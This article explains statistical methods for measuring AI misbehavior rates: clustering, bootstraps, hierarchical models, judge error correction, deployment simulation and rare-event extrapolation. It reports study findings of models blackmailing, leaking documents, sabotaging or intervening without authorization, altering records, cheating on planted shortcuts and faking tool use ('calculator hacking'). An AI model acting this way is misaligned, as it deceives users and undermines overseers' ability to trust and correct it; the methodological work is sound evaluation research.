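**Clustered standard errors** are a method Miller borrows from the social sciences. The method scores each run 1 for misbehavior or 0 for clean, then subtracts the overall rate from each score. It adds up these differences within each scenario and squares each scenario's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the total number of runs. When every scenario has the same number of runs, the result is almost the same as the standard error from treating each scenario's rate as a single observation.

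The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which asks each math question in ten languages, the ratio was 1.9, implying a ρ of about 0.28.

The method works less well with few scenarios. Suppose a model has five runs on each of ten scenarios and misbehaves in all five runs of two scenarios, three runs of another, and none of the rest. Its misbehavior rate is 26%. The standard error is 6 points if the runs are independent and 14 points with clustering. Using 2.26 clustered standard errors instead of 1.96, as is usual for ten observations, gives an interval from −5% to 57%. The width is about right, but the lower end is impossible, which suggests that the bell curve fits badly.

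The **cluster bootstrap** works like the ordinary bootstrap, except that it draws whole scenarios and keeps all the runs of each one. A hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the runs within each chosen scenario, which Anglin notes is more conservative. With five runs per scenario and a ρ of 0.5, its intervals would be about 6% wider than the cluster bootstrap's, because it counts some of the chance variation within scenarios twice.

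Resampling only the runs can greatly understate uncertainty. In a simulation by researchers at Meta for *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, 95% intervals computed by resampling only the runs contained the true average just 17% of the time. Coverage rose to 56% when the researchers also resampled each scenario's settings, such as the app's data and appearance, and reached 95% only when they resampled the scenarios as well.

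AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a hierarchical bootstrap for its uncertainty bands, redrawing tasks and runs 1,000 times. The same procedure would work for AISI's cheating rates.

Like the ordinary bootstrap, both versions give an interval of zero width if no run misbehaved. Anglin addresses this by adding one made-up group to the data before drawing samples.

**Hierarchical models.** These treat each scenario's underlying rate as a draw from a wider distribution and estimate that distribution from the data. For one model on several scenarios, a simple version is

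k_j ~ Binomial(m_j, p_j)

ln[p_j/(1 − p_j)] = μ + u_j, with u_j ~ Normal(0, σ)

Scenario j has k_j misbehaving runs out of m_j and an underlying rate of p_j. The second line converts that rate to log-odds and splits it into an average μ and the scenario's own deviation u_j, where σ measures how much scenarios differ. A comparison of two models adds a term for the gap between them and should let that gap vary between scenarios. If the gap is held constant, the interval for it will usually be too narrow.

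*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software that AISI researchers built for such models. The software uses partial pooling across scenarios and is meant to remain stable with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

A hierarchical model also handles unequal group sizes. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because there were many more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate is halfway between the two groups' scores. In a misbehavior study that runs one scenario 500 times and the others 20 times, the larger group would likewise have too much influence on a plain average.

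This approach takes more work and can go wrong in more ways, because researchers have to choose priors and check that the software's random search has settled on a stable answer. Luettgau and colleagues also suggest concluding that two models perform equivalently when one's interval lies inside the other's. That rule is too lenient, and an equivalence test is safer, because the intervals from a tiny study can be so wide that one lies inside the other even when the models are very different.

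*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) found that methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates, which could make models seem to differ when they didn't. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates changed considerably with the amount of data. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of reasoning's effect on performance were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. The paper promotes the HiBayES software, so an independent comparison would be useful.

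| Method | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered standard errors | Dozens of scenarios with similar numbers of runs | Poor intervals when few scenarios produce any misbehavior |
| Cluster bootstrap | Dozens of scenarios and a complicated statistic, such as a ratio or rank | The same, and zero width when every run is clean |
| Hierarchical model | Few scenarios, uneven numbers of runs, or several levels of grouping | Needs priors, checks and some expertise |

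For 95 tasks with five runs each, clustered standard errors on the paired differences would probably be enough. If nearly all the cheating came from five or six tasks, a hierarchical model would be safer.

### Dividing a fixed budget

When adding scenarios takes no extra effort, the best design is to run as many scenarios as possible, once each. The next table divides 475 runs among scenarios in five ways, assuming a rate of 10% and a ρ of 0.5. The standard error is for the average rate across scenarios of the same kind.

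| Scenarios | Runs of each | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 475 | 1 | 475 | 1.4 points |
| 95 | 5 | 158 | 2.4 points |
| 19 | 25 | 37 | 5 points |
| 5 | 95 | 10 | 10 points |
| 1 | 475 | 2 | 21 points |

Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Their example assumes that results vary much more between tasks than between repeated runs of the same task. Running 100 tasks four times each then gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

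In practice, writing a realistic scenario can take days, and another run may cost a few cents. If one new scenario costs as much as c runs, the most precise design for the money uses about

m = √[c × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

runs of each scenario. Suppose a scenario costs $500 to write and test. With long agent runs at $4.80 each, c is about 104, and a ρ of 0.5 gives about 10 runs per scenario. With text-only runs at six cents each, it gives about 91. A study with 100 cheap runs per scenario isn't necessarily badly designed, but it still needs more than one scenario if its authors want to say how a model behaves in general.

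If the number of scenarios is fixed, extra repeats soon add little precision. Miller works through a case in which every underlying rate from 0% to 100% is equally common. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

Repeating runs is still useful because, with one run per scenario, researchers can't tell a model that misbehaves in every run of a tenth of the scenarios from one that misbehaves in a tenth of the runs of every scenario. The first has a few specific failures that its developer might find and fix, while the second could misbehave in any scenario. Telling them apart takes at least two runs per scenario, and measuring ρ well takes more. Mustahsan and colleagues found that their estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs on structured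 tasks and 32 or more on complex reasoning.

### Scenarios tuned to particular models

All these formulas treat the scenarios as a fair sample of some wider population. But researchers who look for misbehavior usually choose scenarios by rewriting a situation until some model misbehaves in it.

Suppose two models are equally prone to sabotage. Each model sabotages in 90% of runs on its own random tenth of the versions of a scenario, and never on the rest. A researcher rewrites the scenario until model A sabotages something, then runs both models on that version. Model A's rate will be about 90%. Nine times out of ten, model B's rate will be zero, and the researcher will find a large gap between two equally risky models.

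More runs would only make that misleading gap look more certain. Replacing the early runs with new ones removes the luck in those runs but doesn't fix the gap, because the scenario is still the one that happened to affect model A.

Anthropic tuned its 2025 blackmail scenario on two Claude models, and Lynch and colleagues developed each of their 2026 scenarios on only a few models. They warn that other models' lower misbehavior rates may be partly due to the team not finding the version of a scenario most likely to make those models fail.

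The model used to tune a scenario doesn't always have the highest misbehavior rate in it. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the two main models used to develop the sabotage scenario, but it intervened without authorization in 8 of 20 runs, fewer than Kimi K2.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the 2025 study, Gemini 2.5 Flash tied with Claude Opus 4 for the highest blackmail rate, although nobody had tuned the scenario on it.

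The bias therefore weakens the evidence from low rates much more than the evidence from high ones. A high rate for a model that was not used in the search is good evidence of a real tendency, because the researchers did not fit the scenario to that model.

A fairer design gives each model its own search with the same budget, then runs every model on every scenario found. In the example with two equally risky models, each would look worse on the scenarios tuned on it, and their averages would be about equal. Another option is to write all the scenarios before testing any model and keep every one, including those in which no model misbehaves. AISI's hacking tasks are closer to this, because their purpose was to measure skill, not to provoke cheating.

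More capable models may still have less reason to cheat, because they can solve more tasks honestly. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, but five models are too few to rule one out.

### When a new scenario reverses the order

Anthropic's blackmail and espionage scenarios rank the 16 models very differently. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96 runs and GPT-4.1 in 80, but GPT-4.1 leaked documents in 99 runs and Claude Opus 4 in 57. Even the smaller gap has a p-value of about 0.001, so two studies that each used only one of these scenarios could have reached firm but opposite conclusions about which of these two models was worse.

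The 2026 scenarios contain a similar reversal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened without authorization in 11 of 20 runs of the sabotage scenario and Grok 4.3 in 3 (p = 0.02). In the fraud scenario, Grok 4.3 altered company records in 19 of 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. A very obedient model would do well in the first scenario, where interfering with the experiment means defying the people in charge, and badly in the second, where altering the records means obeying the user. Averaging the two rates would hide this difference, so a report should give them separately.

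Smaller changes can also have large effects. When Anthropic removed the goal conflict from the blackmail scenario and kept the threat of replacement, the gap between Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 grew from 16 points to about 86. In the 22-model replication, one added instruction cut GPT-4.1's blackmail rate from 91% to 9%. These edits changed the information or instructions given to the model, not only the wording.

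There is less evidence on purely superficial changes, and most of it measures ability rather than misbehavior. The Meta researchers gave three leading models the same phone tasks with different stored data, color themes or starting screens. Success rates moved by an average of 9 to 21 points, depending on the model and the type of change. If misbehavior rates are similarly sensitive, a change of wording could easily reverse the order of two models that are 10 points apart.

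Researchers can test for this without adding runs by replacing 100 runs of one text with five runs of each of 20 versions that differ in names, company details and phrasing. The versions then form an extra level of grouping in the analysis. If model A misbehaves more than model B in 18 of the 20, the wording probably isn't responsible for the gap. If the model that misbehaves more keeps changing from version to version, the gap in any one version is weak evidence about the models.

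## When the judge mislabels runs

Rewording a scenario 20 ways doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. Intervals and statistical tests can't correct for that mistake. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about studies of attacks on AI systems.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Two numbers describe a judge that gives yes-or-no labels. *Sensitivity* is the share of misbehaving runs that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged. If r is the underlying rate, then on average

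observed rate = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is real misbehavior that the judge catches, and the second is false alarms.

A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity will wrongly flag about 100 of 10,000 runs from a model that never misbehaves, giving an observed rate of about 1.0%. If a model misbehaves in 0.5% of runs, or 50 of 10,000, the same judge will correctly flag about 45 of them and wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,950 clean runs. The observed rate is then about 1.4%, and more than two thirds of the flagged runs are false positives.

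More runs don't correct the error from mislabeling. The Wilson interval for 145 flagged runs out of 10,000 is about 1.2% to 1.7%, which already excludes the underlying rate of 0.5%.

| Underlying rate | Observed rate | Share of flagged runs that are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1.4% | 69% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 17% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 1% |
| 96% | 86.4% | 0.05% |

The judge's mistakes make the reported misbehavior rate too high when the true rate is below about 9%, and too low when it is above that. At about 9%, the judge's false positives and false negatives cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for calculating this point.

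False alarms also make real differences harder to detect. With a perfect judge, a study needs about 1,600 runs per model to have 80% power to distinguish a model that misbehaves in 0.5% of runs from one that never does. With this judge, it needs about 9,600, because the first model gets 45 more flagged runs per 10,000 than the second, and both get about a hundred false alarms.

### The UK institute's sabotage tests

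In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether four Claude models (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) would sabotage AI safety research. Such sabotage is rare enough that false alarms matter a great deal. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes the 297 scenarios used, in which the models worked as research agents inside an AI company. Language models graded the transcripts, and people reviewed them.

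The institute found no unprompted sabotage by any of the four models, although its chart of the judge's labels shows some rates above zero. Its staff reviewed those by hand and attributed them to "errors in the LLM judge". Without that review, readers would have thought that some of the models occasionally committed sabotage.

An earlier round of the tests had the same problem. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested three Claude models and GPT-5. People read some of the runs that the judge had flagged, and every one they read was a false alarm. In most of them, the model had done something less than ideal but given a reasonable justification. The researchers say the judge was hard to tune because they had no confirmed sabotage to tune it on, so they relied on human review.

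Reviewing flagged runs removes false alarms but can't find sabotage that the judge missed. With no confirmed cases, the institute also couldn't measure the judge's sensitivity on these runs. An evaluator can instead test the judge on transcripts deliberately written to include sabotage. The institute already had some from a second test, in which another model wrote the start of a sabotage attempt to see whether the tested model would continue it. (Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never.) Sensitivity measured this way could still be too high, since sabotage written for a test may be easier to spot than real sabotage.

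### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Researchers who know a judge's sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for the underlying rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the result in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the observed rate of 1.445%, this gives (0.01445 − 0.01)/0.89, or 0.5%.

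The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that labels at random. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator, so the correction is unreliable for a poor judge.

In practice, researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from runs that people have labelled, and the interval has to include that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues use a standard error with three parts:

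√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here p is the observed rate in n runs, r is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Human labellers marked m₀ runs as clean and m₁ as misbehaving. The full method also makes small adjustments like those in the Agresti–Coull interval.

Suppose the judge flags 30 of 1,000 runs, and correcting for its errors gives a rate of 2.2%. The width of the interval around that rate depends heavily on how precisely the researchers have estimated the judge's error rates.

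| Evidence about the judge | Runs | 95% interval for the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates known exactly | 1,000 | 1.2% to 3.7% |
| Correct on 198 of 200 clean and 45 of 50 misbehaving runs | 1,000 | 0% to 4.2% |
| The same | Unlimited | 0% to 3.6% |
| Correct on 1,980 of 2,000 clean and 45 of 50 misbehaving runs | 1,000 | 1.1% to 3.8% |

With 200 hand-labelled clean runs, the study can't rule out a misbehavior rate of zero, however many more runs it adds. To do so, it would need to label more clean runs by hand. When misbehavior is rare, r² is tiny, so uncertainty about sensitivity hardly matters and most of the hand labels should go to clean runs. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten clean and ten misbehaving runs, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

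The corrected rate is negative whenever the observed rate is below the judge's false alarm rate. If a model never misbehaves and the judge's specificity is 99%, about 37% of 100-run studies will have no flagged runs. For those studies, the correction gives (0 − 0.01)/0.89, or −1.1%. Many researchers replace a negative result with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does for observed rates below 3.2%. Using zero is sensible for a chart, but a table should keep the original number, because raising negative results to zero makes the average across many results too high.

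A strongly negative corrected rate can also mean that the estimate of the judge's specificity is wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for one film catalog were below zero because the specificity was estimated from only three labels.

### When errors differ between developers

If a judge has the same error rates for every model, its mistakes shrink the gaps between models but don't create or reverse them. Comparisons between developers can mislead because a judge may label one company's transcripts less accurately than another's. In this example, model A is the reference, model B's writing style triggers false alarms, and model C's transcripts don't show the reasoning that would reveal its misbehavior.

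| Model | Underlying rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 90% | 99% | 2.8% |
| B | 2% | 90% | 96% | 5.7% |
| C | 5% | 40% | 99% | 3.0% |

A and B misbehave equally often, but with 1,000 runs each, the judge would flag about 28 runs of A and 57 of B, and Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.002. C misbehaves two and a half times as often as A, but the judge would flag both at almost the same rate.

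Writing style can strongly affect judges. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested whether additions such as an apology or a citation change which of two answers a judge considers safer. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), such surface features, especially apologies, could flip up to 98% of a judge's safety preferences. Choosing between two answers differs from labelling one run, so the effect on a misbehavior rate may be much smaller. But developers train their models to refuse and apologize in different ways.

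Hidden reasoning affected the UK institute's own results. Souly and colleagues counted how often models mentioned that they might be in a test. With reasoning switched on, the rate was 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.1% for the early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and zero for GPT-5. The institute could read the Claude models' full reasoning but not GPT-5's, and GPT-5 also wrote less when it used tools. The zero is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-5 suspected a test. Hidden reasoning would also make it harder for a judge to find signs of deliberate deception. Researchers can make such comparisons fairer by also judging every model on its actions and visible messages alone.

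A judge might also favor models from its own developer, but the evidence is mixed. In *TraceDance* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own responses about 0.22 points more generously than other models' responses, while Claude Opus 4.8 showed no such bias. Removing the GPT judge from a panel of three widened the gap between the two models' pass rates from 5.4 to 9.3 points, but their ranks stayed the same.

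*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a case in which judges' errors reversed a comparison between two models. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on biology questions was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. Two judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and their labels put Gemma behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points, with intervals that excluded zero. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same sensitivity and specificity for both models widened these false gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for each model produced intervals too wide to be useful.

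A reversal this large is probably unusual, because these were right-or-wrong answers from two fairly small models in biology, a subject the judges graded badly. It is still a strong reason not to measure a judge's accuracy on one developer's model and apply the result to another's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference in J between models and an interval for that difference.

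### How much a different judge changes the rate

Researchers can measure the effect of the judge by having two judges label the same transcripts. *MUSE* (2026) used GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to grade the same 190 replies to harmful requests. GPT-4o found full compliance in 12.1% and GPT-5.2 in 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements about full compliance, GPT-4o found it and GPT-5.2 did not, so the disagreements don't average out as random mistakes would.

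*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect overall. Seven AI agents worked on prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the public test score but failed on hidden data. The study's two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, labelled an average of 57.1% of runs as cheating. GLM-5.2, whose developer had no agent in the study, labelled 59.5% as cheating.

The judges disagreed much more on the task where cheating was least common, which an overall agreement figure would hide. The task's labels were coin flips, so no honest method could beat 50%. The judges had to decide whether an agent had used the public test labels in its final submission or only looked at them. One judge found cheating in 11.7% of these runs and the other in 21.0%.

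Some judges disagree because they define the misbehavior differently. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) took 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer and checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The share that did not was 25.6% using a search for set phrases, 17.4% when a panel of three models also reviewed the cases the search had missed, and 30.3% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models for acknowledging hints under the panel method, but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4.

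In a typical disputed case, the model mentions that a professor suggested answer B, then works through the problem and reaches B "independently". The phrase search counts the mention as an acknowledgment. Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't, because the model doesn't give the hint as a reason for its answer. Both readings are defensible, so a correction formula can't determine which rate is right. The researchers have to choose a definition of acknowledgment before they compare models.

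A judge can be very accurate when the behavior is clear-cut. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses when looking for cheating on unambiguous programming problems. The same paper notes that judges have done worse on larger programming projects, which are closer to the work agents now do.

### Checking the judge by hand

Researchers should check the judge's totals for implausible results before reading any transcripts. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a small model appeared to answer every trivia question correctly because the software searched each verdict for the word "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT". The researchers had saved the transcripts, so they fixed the error in minutes by regrading them.

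The main check then has four steps.

1. Draw a random set of runs from every model, mix them together, and have two people label them separately. Hide the model's name and the judge's label, because people tend to be drawn toward a label they have already seen.
2. If the judge flagged only a few dozen runs, have people read all of them.
3. Draw a random sample of the unflagged runs from each model and read those too.
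4. For each model, publish how many runs the judge and the people both flagged, how many only one of them flagged, and how many neither did.

The first step is enough when misbehavior is common. When it is rare, 100 random runs may contain no misbehavior at all, so most of the information comes from the second and third steps. A second AI judge is useful but can't replace the people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges may share blind spots, so agreement between them doesn't establish that they are right.

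Suppose the judge flags 14 of a model's 1,000 runs, and human reviewers confirm misbehavior in five of them. The reviewers also read 200 of the 986 unflagged runs and find no misbehavior. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of the unflagged runs, or about 15, could still contain misbehavior. So at least five runs in the study contain misbehavior, and as many as about 20 could. Reading more unflagged runs can narrow that range.

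Unflagged runs are worth checking, even though nearly all of them are clean. In one batch of customer conversations in *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't account for these defects, because it turns an observed rate of zero into zero or less. Testing the judge on cases found by hand, as the UK institute did with its cheating monitor, can reveal such misses.

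The percentage of runs on which the judge and the people agree is a poor summary when misbehavior is rare. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 99% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that never flags anything has a kappa of 0. When a model misbehaves in 0.5% of runs, the judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity also has about 99% agreement, but its kappa is only 0.46. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of labels, with a kappa of 0.62. Because kappa depends on how common the behavior is, a report should also include the counts from the fourth step.

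The number of cases behind a judge's error rate shows how precise that rate is. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) compared five AI judges with human experts and reported the number of cases for each error rate. In one part of the test, GPT-5 passed 3 of the 51 responses that the experts had failed, an error rate of 5.9% with a Wilson interval of 2% to 16%. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tested models from several developers, states that no person checked its judge's verdicts. To limit the effect of judge errors, it uses fixed programs to determine what they can and forbids the judge to contradict them. A program can reliably record whether an agent sent a file or changed a record, so a judge is needed only for questions such as whether the agent meant to deceive anyone.

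## Estimating rates too low to see in hundreds of runs

Even a perfect judge can't detect misbehavior that never occurs during the test. A behavior that appears once in 100,000 conversations has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a study of 100 runs. If a billion people each had one conversation a day with the same model, the behavior would occur about 10,000 times a day.

By the rule of three, it takes about 300,000 runs without misbehavior to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000. A much smaller study will almost always find no misbehavior at that rate. Wu and Hilton explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) that researchers can't tell from such a result whether the probability is 1 in 10 billion or 10 billion times smaller. To estimate such low rates, researchers can run far more conversations, extrapolate from the prompts that come closest to causing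 misbehavior, or make misbehavior more common and then adjust the estimate to account for the change.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

In June 2026 OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), which describes a five-step method for testing a new model on conversations that the company's users had already had with an older one.

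1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior and add any to the list of categories.
4. Fix the judge's instructions for each category, then count the replies it flags. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, use the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

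In effect, the method runs each of a very large number of scenarios once. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories it tracked, 11 were kinds of prohibited content, such as hate, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

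Some categories had no flagged replies, which makes it impossible to say how many times too high or too low their forecasts were. The researchers therefore used the Jeffreys prior to estimate every rate as (k + ½)/(n + 1), where k is the number of flagged replies and n is the total number of replies. For 0 cases in 200,000 replies, this gives 0.25 per 100,000. Ratios based on that number mean very little because it comes entirely from the formula.

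They also calculated how common a new kind of misbehavior would have to be for their audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations to find it reliably, assuming the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. A behavior with a rate of about 1 in 35,000 (0.003%) would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such behaviors, the chance of missing any of them would be at most 5%.

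The audit found nothing new, but the 5% figure assumes that it catches anything that appears ten times. The main evidence for this assumption is one earlier success, when the researchers applied the method retrospectively to GPT-5.1 and found "calculator hacking". In this behavior, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

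The rate of a type of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across the three model changes. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, including all four that involved GPT-5.4. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that caused misbehavior in the past, got the direction right in seven.

The evidence that the simulation is better than the usual test is weaker than it looks from those totals. The two methods differed in only five cases. The simulation was right in all five, but if the methods were equally good, one or the other would be right in all five about 6% of the time. Three of the five cases were about extremism, where the usual test had found no violations by any model and so couldn't predict a change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the usual test nine times.

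According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, a small error for such rare behavior. However, the same judge labelled the simulated and the real replies. If it wrongly flagged 10 replies in every 100,000, the predicted and measured rates would both be too high by about that much, and the forecast would still look accurate.

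The next table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
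| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A developer relying on the simulation would have expected calculator hacking to nearly disappear, but it tripled. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own real conversations. The rates still differed from the real ones, so the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

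Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). Its estimate was closer to the real rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This makes the simulation useful for spotting large changes, although a developer can't know beforehand which categories will have them.

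For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models. Changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions during deployment may explain some of this variation. Two developers' rates from different months could therefore differ noticeably even if their models were equally safe.

Models rarely recognize the conversations as tests, which is a clear advantage over written scenarios. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of runs from each type of traditional evaluation in the study.

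Agents are harder to simulate because their runs depend on files and websites that change. For 120,000 internal coding runs, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools. When this model could consult the original run, the code, and past tool results, a GPT-5.4 judge could no longer tell simulated runs from real ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's methods.

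The method requires a huge store of recent private conversations, which normally only the developer has. It also assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. If two developers each simulated their own deployments, their rates wouldn't be comparable, because their users ask for different things and their judges apply different rules.

### Using public conversations to compare developers

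Outside researchers can run the same procedure on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. Any model with an API can generate new replies to them, so researchers can test models from different developers on the same conversations.

Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 WildChat conversations and three OpenAI models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

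In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) compared 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, the auditing tool that Lynch and colleagues used, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

This agreement is surprising because Petri uses invented high-stakes situations and WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mainly detect common failures, such as made-up facts or giving in too easily to users. If so, the agreement may provide little evidence about rare, severe misbehavior.

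They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Switching the judge to OpenAI's o3 reversed only 5 of the 105 pairs, but o3 could have the same bias, so a judge from another developer would be a better check.

WildChat also gives poor estimates for agents. For the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. Nobody has compared WildChat estimates with real rates for models from developers other than OpenAI, so the accuracy found for OpenAI's models may not carry over to them.

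The number of replies needed is still the main obstacle to measuring rare behavior. The sample-size formula gives about 2.4 million replies per model to tell a rate of 1 in 100,000 from one of 2 in 100,000. At six cents each, these would cost about $140,000 per model, and WildChat doesn't contain enough conversations.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A prompt that has never caused misbehavior may still have a small chance of doing so. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for a few hundred prompts and use the highest values to forecast how high it would be for the worst prompt among many thousands.

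The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. According to the theory, the highest values from many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern and convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should then fall along a straight line:

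ln(share of prompts above the score) = a × score + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. For the worst of n prompts, they set the share to 1/n, which gives

score = −(ln n + b)/a

and convert the score back with p = exp(−exp(−score)).

Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the tenth-highest elicitation probability (the top 1%) is 1 in a million (10^−6) and the highest (the top 0.1%) is 1 in 10,000 (10^−4). Under the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds (from −6 to −4). The highest probability among 10,000 prompts would therefore be about 10^−2.67, or 1 in 460, and among 100,000 prompts about 1 in 60.

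Small measurement errors grow quickly in the forecast. If the highest probability in the test were 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 1 in 340. Fitting ten points instead of two helps, but the forecast still depends on a few prompts.

The main experiments tested two Claude models and their base versions with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, the researchers forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

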